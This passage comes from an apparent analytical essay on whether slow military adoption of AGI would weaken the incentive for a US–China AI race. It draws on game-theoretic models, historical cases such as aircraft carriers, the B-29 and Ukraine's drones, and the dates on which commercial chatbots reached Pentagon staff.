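(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the expected prize a country gains by accelerating while its rival is cautious. If c is larger, the countries are in a coordination game in which each holds back if it expects the other to. These are the same incentives as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

In this model, countries bear the shared cost when AGI arrives but would gain a military prize only after adoption. Suppose A − B is worth 100, x is 0.3 and c is 18. If the prize is immediate, accelerating gains a country 20, which is more than 18, so both accelerate. Now suppose both militaries need five years to adopt AGI and both governments discount future benefits by 5% a year. The same prize is then worth about 78 when AGI arrives, and accelerating gains a country just under 16, which is less than 18. The delay turns the prisoner's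 dilemma into a coordination game, even though the usable lead is as long as before.

This result assumes that the prize is entirely military and that all the harm arrives with AGI. But some of the dangers that Abraham and colleagues include in c, such as people using AI to create new weapons, might also take years to appear. Companies can also sell AGI to customers without waiting for an army to adopt it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market is large enough, firms race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Slow military adoption would do little to change that commercial incentive.

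Other models assume the opposite timing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), strategic defeat is an immediate risk, while misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, is a future one. That makes safety easy to postpone. If armies took years to use AGI but a misaligned system could do harm as soon as it existed, misalignment would be the earlier risk.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that neither patience nor fear of catastrophe would stop a race that had already begun. A state that holds back still suffers if its rival deploys a dangerous AGI, so the cost of catastrophe counts equally against deploying and holding back, and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss. Similarly, in Abraham and colleagues' model, once one country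 accelerates, both bear the shared cost whatever the other does.

Tan's result holds however much or little governments discount the future, so postponing the prize would not change it. But it does depend on the second mover getting almost nothing, and Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize would eliminate the suicide region. A lag would have a similar effect only if it gave the second mover time to catch up.

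### Repeated choices and shared risks

Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" associated with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes competition and instability worse. The outlook improves only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to more actors. These risks could give both countries a reason to cooperate on preventing that spread.

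A delay could change Root's results in both directions. If a wonder weapon took five years to follow a breakthrough, the breakthrough would be less alarming. But even without the weapons, the first game still ends in mutual sabotage, and the delay would give the trailing state longer to consider a preventive attack before its rival grew stronger. The shared risks would probably be less affected, because thieves could steal a model or its developers could lose control of it before any army learned to use it. A long lag could therefore make those risks matter more relative to the military prize and strengthen the case for cooperation.

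Sabotage may be harder than the first game implies. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme aren't credible, because neither country could carry them out effectively without nuclear weapons. If that is right, a long lag would help a trailing state less.

Root's finding about repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate. Abraham and colleagues explain that if patient countries don't know when the game will end, they can keep cooperating by threatening to accelerate permanently after any cheating. If both countries know which round is the last, each will accelerate in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the start.

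Abraham and colleagues adapt this to AGI by giving it some chance of arriving in each round. If that chance is small, the countries' decisions depend more on what they gain from AI before AGI arrives, and cooperation is easier to sustain as long as caution brings them more in that time. This supports the distance claim, that AGI is far off, rather than the delay claim, that armies will be slow to use it, because the game ends before any army starts adopting AGI. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they combine the benefits of development and adoption, and they suggest modelling the two as separate strategies. They note that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models while China concentrates on spreading them.

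The games in Armstrong et al. and Roussel et al. also end when somebody builds the AI, so they leave out the coordination window, the period in which rivals could agree on limits before a capability changes the military balance. These models can show how a lag might change the value of winning, but not whether states would use the extra time to negotiate. States might not always want to negotiate. A comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that both sides may prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the risk of catastrophe is very low.

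### Six observable tests

Evidence could count against the adoption-lag argument's premise, that the lag will be long, or against what the argument infers from it.

Four kinds of evidence would count against the premise:

1. Armed forces put new models to use within months of release, in tasks that change outcomes. Choosing targets would count, but drafting memos would not.
2. A low-integration use, one that needs little new hardware, doctrine or training, shifts the military balance by itself. If hackers could disable an enemy's air defences with a new model, it would matter less that the rest of the army needed ten years to adopt it.
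3. War removes most of the lag. Peacetime records would then overstate how long a state at war would have before its enemy could use AGI.
4. AI shortens its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to older weapons, testing the result and training the people who will use it.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared a military that can't do so to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Each of these four findings would suggest that the obstacle is easier to remove than his comparison implies. But the evidence has to cover both sides to show who benefits. If American and Chinese lags both fell from ten years to one, a six-month capability lead would still be a six-month usable lead, and there would be nine fewer years to negotiate.

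Two kinds of evidence would count against the inference:

5. States race even when they expect a long lag. This test needs evidence of what leaders believed at the time. A government that races because it expects to use AGI immediately doesn't contradict the argument, since it rejects the premise.
6. A coordination window passes unused. If rivals had years between the arrival of a capability and its military use but made no serious attempt to limit it, the extra time did not produce coordination. A single failure could have many causes, so repeated failures across different technologies would be much stronger evidence.

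## Historical cases of slow peacetime adoption

The claim that armed forces take years or decades to adopt a new technology rests mostly on history. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is one of the main attempts to explain the delay. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises it, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it.

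Rich countries can usually afford new military technology, but adopting it can also require organisational change. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz writes that this change is hardest when a technology disrupts what a force sees as its main job or threatens the status of its elite. He contrasts two American projects. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, was easier to adopt because it didn't threaten any high-status group. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself, could have been much more disruptive, and the US military failed to fund it. If Horowitz's theory is right, an air force might quickly accept AGI as an assistant to its planners but take much longer to accept it as a replacement for its pilots.

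### The aircraft carrier

Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, so they saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that attacked on its own.

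But *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes how even the US Navy took a long time to act on this idea. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* launched a mock attack on the Panama Canal and achieved complete surprise. In a 1932 exercise, the *Lexington* carried out a simulated air attack on Pearl Harbor. The official reports on both exercises focused on operational shortcomings. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King's guidance warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Navy had seven carriers and trained pilots, but it still expected battleships to decide a war at sea.

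The US Navy ended its battleship programme after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, according to Military Strategy Magazine. The Navy still didn't know how to use several carriers together. Off Guadalcanal later that year, its carriers fought alone or in loose pairs with improvised communications, and it lost the *Wasp* and the *Hornet*. By early 1944, its carriers operated in coordinated groups, shared a radar picture of the sky and followed standard procedures, so commanders could move a ship between groups without retraining its crew.

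The US Navy took 15 years to get from the Panama exercise to a mature way of fighting with carriers, and the last stage happened under the pressure of war. Money doesn't explain most of the delay, since the Navy already owned the ships.

The British experience matters more for the racing argument. The Royal Navy had the lead in carrier capability but lost it because it took longer than its rivals to adopt carrier warfare, and the extra delay was longer than its head start. But difficult adoption can also protect a leader. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China's navy was only starting to become competent at it after two decades of work.

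The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than this case suggests. Horowitz also tested it on 233 terrorist groups and concluded that less flexible organisations were less likely to adopt suicide bombing. Critics writing for H-Diplo, a scholarly forum on international history, corrected what they saw as problems in the research design and found that the results no longer supported the theory. They still think organisational obstacles slow the spread of military innovations, and cite their own research on drones as evidence.

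### Electricity

AI has uses in almost every part of an armed force, unlike the carrier, which is one kind of ship. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, therefore compare AI with electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere and delivers its full benefits only after other technologies and working practices have adapted to it. They argue that its military effects are broad and delayed, and that some come indirectly, through more productive factories.

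The electrical dynamo dates from 1871. Ding and Dafoe trace what happened next for two uses of electricity, each in a service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late:

| Use | First introduced | First used in war | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | No date given; other navies used it in 1904–05 | 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with little effect | 1938, in Germany |
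| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | Early 1870s | 1914–18 | 1914, on half the battle fleet |
| Electrically powered machine guns in the US Army | 1950s | 1960s | 1960s |

Organisational resistance accounts for part of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Captains at sea had largely made their own decisions, and senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority because it let people on shore give them orders. Other uses came late because they needed further inventions. Radar relied on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888, but it became important only in the Second World War.

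Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, a narrower technology that navies adopted in the same period. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet. Ding and Dafoe conclude that this delay was relatively short.

However, these dates show little difference between submarines and naval radio. The British navy fitted its fleet with radio in 1900 and had a patchy global network by 1914, so radio took about as long as submarines. Electricity looks much slower mainly because it had so many uses, some of which began decades after others. The date in the table's last row may reflect when somebody wanted an electrically powered machine gun more than how slowly armies adopt technology.

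An army might take 40 years to absorb AGI fully but find a first important use for it within five, and the argument for racing requires only one decisive use.

The history of electricity gives some reason to doubt that a single decisive military use of AI will appear. Many people expected electricity to have one. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would send waves of electricity across hundreds of miles to consume everything in their path. Those weapons never arrived, and electricity changed war through radio, searchlights, the control of guns and factory production. Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, and Horowitz (2018) concedes that they are arguably an exception to the rule that organisations determine a technology's impact. Slow electrification is good evidence about AGI only if AGI's military effects resemble electricity's more than the bomb's.

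### Eight barriers in the US military

Delays like these continued after the Second World War. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, points out that early laser-guided bombs and the US Navy's first attempts at networked battle management worked long before they were widely used. Long testing, disputes between services and slow changes in doctrine kept both in trials or minor roles for years.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives a detailed recent account of the obstacles AI faces. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in August. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, drew on his own service and on interviews with people from the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He used autonomous drones, which can navigate and make decisions without human control, as a case study. He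 sorted the barriers into eight classes:

1. **Technical problems:** small drones can't carry enough computing power to perceive and decide reliably in combat.
2. **Cultural inertia:** officers resist unfamiliar methods, or persist with new ones that have failed.
3. **Bureaucratic processes:** rules for defining, approving and buying equipment move far more slowly than AI develops.
4. **Political obstacles:** Congress protects old programmes and local jobs, and voters or technology workers may object to military AI.
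5. **Industrial challenges:** American factories can't yet make drones in huge numbers, and many components come from China.
6. **Testing and evaluation requirements:** the military must establish that a system is safe and reliable before it relies on it.
7. **Integration complexities:** units need new training, tactics and logistics, and soldiers have to trust the system.
8. **Oversight constraints:** commanders must still approve missions and the use of force.

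Steckler expects a total war to reduce most of these barriers but not all of them.

US law requires the military to test weapons under realistic combat conditions before fielding them. One of Steckler's two examples of how long this can take is the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter for surveillance and targeting. In 2012, the Navy responded to an urgent request by awarding Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract for it. The helicopter flew the next year, but development and assessment took six more years, and the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft.

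The other example is Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), which shoots down ballistic missiles. Its contract dates from 1992 and its tests began in 1995, but after years of failures the Army did not field it until 2008. The manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that the failures came from rushed development and poor quality control.

Both delays had causes besides testing. THAAD's tests revealed that the system didn't work, and skipping them would have put a faulty system into service sooner. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered a cut of nearly 74% to its testing office's staff. Steckler warns that weaker testing could discourage adoption, because soldiers won't use equipment they don't trust.

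A system that passes its tests can still fail when units use it. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow surveillance drones. Infantry units had valued the Shadow, but it took too long to launch to keep up with Apaches and couldn't fly in some wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Apache crews were also too busy to deal with its technical problems. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, yet the Army continued the programme until 2025. Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

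Training can also slow integration. Army operators of larger drones need at least a year of instruction before they can fly real missions, although a new Army course on small drones lasts three weeks. Delays can occur even when no new ship or aircraft has to be built. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain delayed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

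### How far the evidence reaches

Steckler chose cases to illustrate the barriers he was classifying. Fire Scout and THAAD appear in his paper because their testing was slow, so they can't show how long a typical programme takes. A better test would follow every programme that began in a given year, including those that failed. The comparison between electricity and submarines is stronger in this respect because it includes a case its researchers considered fast.

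Steckler also describes a fast case. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Fire Scout took seven years to get from contract to clearance, but LUCAS was much simpler and based on a proven design.

A second weakness is that most of these cases involve hardware. Fire Scout is a helicopter and THAAD fires interceptor missiles, so their delays came partly from problems with engines, airframes and production that a language model wouldn't have. Steckler accepts that software-only AI tools are easier to build and scale, and chatbots are already in military service. But he argues that these tools will still face technical limits, institutional resistance and integration problems.

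Some evidence suggests he is right about institutions. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a 2023 study from a Washington think tank, asked why Ukrainian volunteers could field useful military AI software in weeks when many parts of the Pentagon struggled to do so with far more time and money. Gregory Allen, who wrote the study, told DefenseScoop's *It's about the DOD* (2023) that good AI software depends on repeated development with the people who will use it, and that the Pentagon's structure, requirements and budget process make this much harder.

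Steckler offers an even simpler example of institutional delay. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025, although the test required no technical breakthrough or new factory. But the Army had little to lose from a late fitness test, and it might move faster if it thought an enemy was about to gain a decisive weapon.

There is good evidence that large armed forces often take a decade or more to reorganise around a new technology in peacetime. The evidence is much weaker on how soon they can first make serious use of one, especially if it is software. The modern cases are also nearly all American, so they can't show whether China would be faster.

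### If AI spreads quickly instead

Horowitz's 2018 article also describes a future in which AI reaches many armed forces quickly and no country stays ahead for long, because commercial technologies tend to spread faster than purely military ones. Google, for example, released TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems, to the public in 2015. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* adds that Chinese firms can attract top researchers from abroad with very high salaries.

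Horowitz raises the possibility that some important military uses of AI will have no close civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Armed forces also need to protect their AI from enemies who try to hack or deceive it. Rivals would find such systems harder to copy. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most areas.

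Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies don't necessarily level the balance of power. They say that buying one dynamo doesn't amount to adopting electricity. The Russian navy pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904, but Russia lacked the electrical industry to take full advantage of electrification. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Their argument gives more reason to expect a lasting gap between rich and poor countries than between the United States and China, which both have large AI industries.

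The two sides partly describe different kinds of diffusion. A technology can spread quickly between countries and still spread slowly inside each country's armed forces. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together to move and concentrate an army quickly, and the others then reorganised to do the same.

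Rapid diffusion to everyone would also weaken the racing argument, but for the opposite reason to slow adoption. If a rival can copy a capability within three months and both militaries can use it within a year, the first state's usable lead is only three months, and it would need to gain a lasting advantage in that time. Horowitz similarly argues that one country is unlikely to get far enough ahead in AGI to secure its advantage before others catch up.

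But fast diffusion supports only half of the adoption-lag argument, because it makes being first less valuable without giving states more time to negotiate. In the same example, they would have about a year from the appearance of the first AGI until both armed forces were using it.

A smaller prize wouldn't necessarily stop states from racing either. In a 2018 article, Horowitz expects pressure to compete whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, states will fear that a rival could gain an advantage they can't quickly copy. If it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to race to keep up. A government can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier, but it can't easily see how good the rival's algorithms are, so it may assume the worst.

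## Historical cases of adoption speeded by war

The US Navy experimented with aircraft carriers for more than a decade before Pearl Harbor, then reorganised its fleet around them in little more than two years of fighting. Ukraine has also cut some approvals from years to weeks during its war. If war usually speeds adoption like this, peacetime delays are a poor guide to how soon a state at war could use AGI. But war does not always have this effect, and American troops in Iraq waited years for a kind of armoured vehicle that already existed.

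### American mobilisation before and after Pearl Harbor

When war broke out in Europe in September 1939, the US Army had fewer than 200,000 men. The historian Alan Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, describes soldiers on manoeuvres in 1939 and 1940 using broomsticks as rifles and trucks as tanks. In late 1943 and early 1944, American factories were making almost as many munitions as all the country's allies and enemies combined.

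Some of American industry's conversion to war production came very quickly once the United States entered the war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. On 16 January 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt set up the War Production Board, which could make any company accept war orders. The last civilian car left the production line on 10 February. The car industry went on to make about a fifth of American munitions, including 80% of tanks and tank parts. By the end of the war, the tableware company International Silver was making automatic rifles and surgical instruments.

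But the country had started preparing well before the attack. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study from a Washington defence think tank, finds that most of the new munitions plants were already running when the United States entered the war. By then the Army alone had received more than $34 billion, more than the country spent on the whole of the First World War. Foreign orders had given the aircraft industry an even earlier push. In 1938, Britain and France ordered five times as many American military aircraft as the United States did. American companies still needed about two years to fill those orders, and they had delivered only a fraction of the aircraft when Germany invaded France in May 1940. That July, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, complained that "today we have all of the money and no time".

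The United States reached peak production about two years after Pearl Harbor and about three and a half years after June 1940, when it began a $6 billion programme to equip a larger army and build more factories. The second figure is a better measure of the lag, because the wartime surge relied on those factories. Planners had expected the whole process to take 18 months.

Prewar planning helped even though Roosevelt rejected the military's official mobilisation plan. According to Gropman, more than 90% of the negotiated contracts for weapons and ammunition went to companies that the military had surveyed in the 1920s and 1930s. Other preparations were much less useful. A military board estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the real requirement was nearly a million. Roosevelt tried four mobilisation agencies before Pearl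 Harbor, and Gropman judges that all four failed. The system that finally brought order to the supply of steel, copper and aluminium was not due to take full effect until the third quarter of 1943.

### The proximity fuze and the B-29

The proximity fuze went from laboratory to combat in less than two and a half years. It was a tiny radio set in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell that set off the shell near an aircraft, so gunners no longer had to set the timing in advance. American scientists began work on it in August 1940, with help from British research, and the cruiser USS *Helena* used it to shoot down a Japanese aircraft in January 1943. The main difficulty was making radio parts that could survive the shock of firing. Once that was solved, the Navy had little to reorganise, because the fuze fitted shells for guns it already had. Commanders kept the fuze out of ground battles in Europe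 until December 1944 because they feared that Germany would find an unexploded shell and copy it.

The Army Air Corps asked for a long-range bomber in February 1940 and ordered more than 1,500 B-29s before the first one flew. Boyne (2012), in *The B-29's Battle of Kansas*, estimates that each of the B-29's major features might normally have taken five years to test. The bomber's engine had first run in 1937, but its manufacturer had neglected it in favour of older models it was mass-producing. The engine overheated and sometimes caught fire, and the magnesium in it fed the flames.

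By November 1943, factories had produced fewer than 100 B-29s, and only about 15% of those could fly. Fewer than 70 pilots had qualified on the aircraft. Workers corrected faults on the production line as they found them, but the same corrections were hard to make at other plants. New bombers therefore went straight from the factory to modification centres, where crews often worked outdoors in the Kansas winter. In March 1944 General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, visited Kansas and found no B-29s ready for combat. He called the situation "a disgrace to the Army Air Forces" in a memo quoted in Kirtland Air Force Base's history of the programme.

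An emergency effort got 150 B-29s ready by mid-April. On 5 June, 98 of them set out to attack railway yards in Bangkok, and fewer than two dozen bombs hit the target. Ten days later, 68 took off to bomb a Japanese steelworks, and photographs showed that only one bomb had landed near it. The Air Force also needed suitable bases and tactics. The B-29 became devastating in 1945, after American forces had captured islands closer to Japan and General Curtis LeMay had switched from high-altitude precision bombing to low-level firebombing.

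Boyne writes that engine problems brought down more B-29s than the Japanese did. According to HistoryNet, 414 B-29s were lost while bombing Japan, 147 of them to enemy fighters and anti-aircraft fire and the other 267 to engine fires, other mechanical failures, take-off crashes and similar causes. These figures don't show how many losses began with engine problems, so they support only the broader claim that non-combat causes destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did.

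The rush shortened the B-29's lag, but partly by moving testing into combat, where faults killed crews. Steckler gives two later examples: the M-16 rifles that failed US marines in Vietnam and the untested body armour the Army issued in the early 2000s. A state at war could also field AGI early if it were willing to discover the system's faults in battle.

### Ukraine's drones and the American LUCAS

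Before 2022, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Steckler attributes the change to the threat to the country's survival and to the low price of the drones, which makes a failed design easy to abandon. A Ukrainian soldier he asked about the risk of faulty equipment said that they simply stop using anything that goes bad.

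The two weeks cover only testing and approval. New pilots of first-person-view drones, which they steer through a live video feed, need about three months of training to be even minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Senior leaders also resisted these drones at first, and later drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming, because both seemed too primitive. They changed their minds after Russia gained an early advantage and front-line units demanded the equipment.

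Ukraine's use of AI shows the same difference between a first use and a full transformation. Within a few years of Russia's full-scale invasion, one Ukrainian company was selling AI guidance modules for $300 each, and a March 2025 CSIS report found that AI-assisted navigation had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although their strikes were still imprecise. Yet Steckler reported in August 2026 that every uncrewed system still needed at least one human pilot and that forces had not adopted fully autonomous drones at scale. More than four years of war had spread the AI that already worked well enough but had not solved the harder problem of autonomy.

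LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, is a less clear case of war speeding adoption. The Pentagon unveiled it in July 2025, according to Deccan Herald. Slayton (2026), in *Iran strike marks first time US used new one-way attack drones*, reports that US forces fired it at Tehran on 28 February 2026, about eight months later. The war with Iran began that same day, so the military had already bought the drone and trained a unit to use it. LUCAS is better evidence that a peacetime military can adopt a cheap weapon quickly after seeing it succeed in another country's war.

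The eight-month figure also excludes some of the development. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* concludes that LUCAS is most likely an armed version of the FLM 136, a target drone from the same company that imitates the Shahed for air-defence training. Using a weapon for the first time is also much easier than fielding it in large numbers. In mid-March 2026, more than two weeks after the drone's combat debut, the Pentagon was still only planning to mass-produce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

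### Wars in which the delay remained

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and was soon fighting guerrillas. New counterinsurgency doctrine required no invention or manufacturing, but as Steckler points out, the Army and Marine Corps didn't begin serious work on it for several years. They published their new manual in December 2006.

Better protection against roadside bombs took nearly as long to arrive. Marines in Iraq made an urgent request for mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007. Armies had used vehicles of this kind for decades, so the technology wasn't the obstacle. Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delays.

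A plausible explanation is that Iraq threatened American troops but not the United States itself, so most of the Pentagon could carry on with its existing programmes and procedures. Steckler notes that America usually fights its wars overseas, and that even wartime adoption can take months or years when the country's survival isn't at stake.

Even a threat to a country's survival isn't always enough to make adoption fast, as with Ukraine's F-16 fighters. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and some of Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months, and suffered crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. The F-16 dates from the 1970s, so none of this time went into developing the aircraft.

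Ukraine therefore took two weeks to approve a drone but 15 months to receive its first F-16 in the same war. It could decide for itself whether to try a cheap drone, and it lost little if the drone failed. But it needed foreign governments to part with F-16s and highly trained pilots to fly them, and its desperation could do little to speed up either.

### Which barriers war removes

Steckler considers what would happen to the obstacles to military AI if the United States began a total war tomorrow against an equal such as China. He expects political obstacles to be among the first to go. Congress would pass budgets quickly, and most public resistance to military AI would disappear if Americans saw an enemy using AI against them. Bureaucracy would speed up as officials became more willing to take risks. Officers would probably cling to familiar equipment at first, then change once they saw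 the harm this caused, as Ukraine's leaders did with drones.

Hacker is less confident about politics. Domestic disputes still created significant obstacles to mobilisation in the Second World War, and he warns planners against assuming that a national emergency will remove restrictions.

In Steckler's scenario, testing would become faster, but commanders would still refuse equipment that put their own forces at unacceptable risk. He thinks this would lead the military to prefer large numbers of simple systems to the most advanced autonomous ones. He also doubts that leaders would soon give up their authority to approve the use of force, so human decisions would still slow some missions.

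The barriers that Steckler expects to last are mostly physical or technical. Ukraine still relies on Chinese drone components after years of trying to stop. The United States depends on China for batteries, rare earth minerals and many of the older types of chip that drones use, so in a war with China it would be relying on its enemy for them. More money and better engineers would help with technical problems but might not solve the most complex ones.

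Large-scale integration would also remain difficult. Hundreds of drones on the same stretch of front have to share airspace and radio frequencies, and Ukrainian units have often interfered with their own side's signals. Engineers spend hours making new AI software work on drones from many different makers. However urgent the war, a larger military would have more equipment to connect and more people to train.

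This assessment is a forecast, and Steckler based it mainly on drones. AGI running in existing data centres would need fewer batteries and motors, so the industrial barrier might be lower for uses such as planning or hacking, but it wouldn't disappear. Steckler reports that Ukraine's computing infrastructure is already under strain as the country uses more AI for targeting and coordination, and new data centres take years to build.

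### What wartime speed means for racing

If war sharply shortens the time a military needs to adopt AGI, a state can benefit from an AGI that its armed forces have barely used. Suppose one state builds AGI a year before its rival, and both militaries would need ten years to adopt it in peacetime. A war breaks out six months after the first AGI is built and cuts adoption time to six months. The first state then has a working military AGI one year after building it. The rival builds its own at about that time and needs another six months to field it.

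The first state's usable lead falls from a year to six months, but it comes in the middle of a war instead of a decade later. A government that had counted on ten years to negotiate would have had only six months before the fighting started. America's car industry was a reserve of this kind in 1941. An enemy would have been badly mistaken to feel reassured by how few weapons it was making.

War may not shorten both sides' adoption lags equally, because one side may be better prepared. A state that had neglected its data systems, training and factories could still be slow to adopt AGI during a war, while a rival that had spent years putting ordinary AI to use could adopt it quickly. If the difference between their lags were longer than the first state's lead in developing AGI, the rival would field it first.

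In wartime, forces adopted technology fastest when it fitted equipment they already had or was cheap enough to throw away, as with the proximity fuze and Ukraine's small drones. Preparation before the war mattered much more when forces needed factories, bases or skilled pilots. AGI would probably have uses of both kinds. A state that was behind therefore couldn't rely on its rival's slow peacetime bureaucracy to protect it, and its rival couldn't assume that a lead in AGI would carry over to drones and missiles, which it would still have to manufacture.

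Adoption may also speed up before a war starts, which is a further problem for the adoption-lag argument. The United States sped up its rearmament in the summer of 1940, about 18 months before Japan attacked it, because the fall of France had frightened its leaders. A government that believed a rival's AGI threatened its survival might likewise begin clearing obstacles to adoption before any fighting. The lag could therefore be shortest in the situation that worries people who favour racing.

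Even a frightened military may not have enough time to adopt a new technology. The United States had about four years between its request for the B-29 and the bomber's first raid, and two oceans kept its factories largely safe from attack. Steckler warns that the next major war might not allow such an adjustment period. In a war that lasted only a few months, AGI would help mainly through uses that a military had already adopted or could adopt within weeks.

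## Deployment records from model release to military use

Recent chatbots are a better guide than aircraft carriers or bombers to how soon armed forces could use an AGI that ran as software, because a language model can be installed on computers a military already has, while ships and aircraft must first be built. Since December 2025, the Pentagon has offered commercial chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff through a portal called GenAI.mil. The public record is fairly good on when those staff could first log in, but poor on whether the chatbots have changed anything about how the United States fights.

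### Five milestones

A model can pass five milestones between the company that built it and an army that fights differently because of it:

1. Public release: the company lets anyone use or buy the model.
2. Security authorisation: officials approve it for data of a given sensitivity.
3. Availability to users: military staff can log in and use it.
4. Use in an operation: a unit relies on it in a real mission.
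5. A change in how units fight: forces alter their tactics, training or organisation to take advantage of it.

The length of the adoption lag depends on whether it is measured to when military staff can use a model or to when the model changes how units fight. If the Pentagon put a new chatbot on its staff's computers a month after release but took 15 years to reorganise around it, as the US Navy did with aircraft carriers, the lag would be one month by the first measure and 15 years by the second.

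Both figures are valid because different uses need different milestones. An army that wanted AGI to direct a whole campaign would have to change how its commanders and units work together. A small team of military hackers might need little more than access to the model, so most of the lag could be over once they had it.

The starting date for measuring the delay can also be hard to choose. OpenAI first released ChatGPT in 2022, but the version the Pentagon received in 2026 was far more capable. An AGI from a secret government project might never have a public release. Analysts would then have to measure the delay from when the developers first had a working model, and the armed forces might get that model before anyone else.

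### Dates for five products

The table gives dates for four products and for GPT-4, an OpenAI model that reached a government cloud earlier. Public-release dates are for the first version of each, and a dash marks a step with no date in the announcements. The announcements also give no date for a change in how units fight, so the table omits that milestone.

| Product | First public release | Security authorisation | Availability to users | Use in an operation |
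|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, through Microsoft's government cloud | March 2023 | September 2024 (sensitive unclassified data); February 2025 (secret data) | — | — |
| Claude, on classified networks | March 2023 | By June 2025 | By June 2025 | Reportedly in the 2026 Iran war |
| Gemini, on GenAI.mil | December 2023 | By 9 December 2025 | 9 December 2025 | — |
| Grok, on GenAI.mil | November 2023 | By 31 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | — |
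| ChatGPT, on GenAI.mil | November 2022 | By 31 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | — |

The GPT-4 dates come from Microsoft (2025), which sells OpenAI's models through a cloud service called Azure OpenAI. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, approved the service for sensitive unclassified data about 18 months after GPT-4's release and for secret data about five months after that. The approvals covered the service rather than one model, and OpenAI had released newer models by then. The dates therefore show when the military could use OpenAI's technology on that cloud, but not when anyone started using it.

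*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Staff could use Google's Gemini on the GenAI.mil portal 148 days after the Pentagon announced the contracts, but they waited 413 days, almost nine months longer, for xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because the contracts were for AI agents in national security work and not specifically for the portal.

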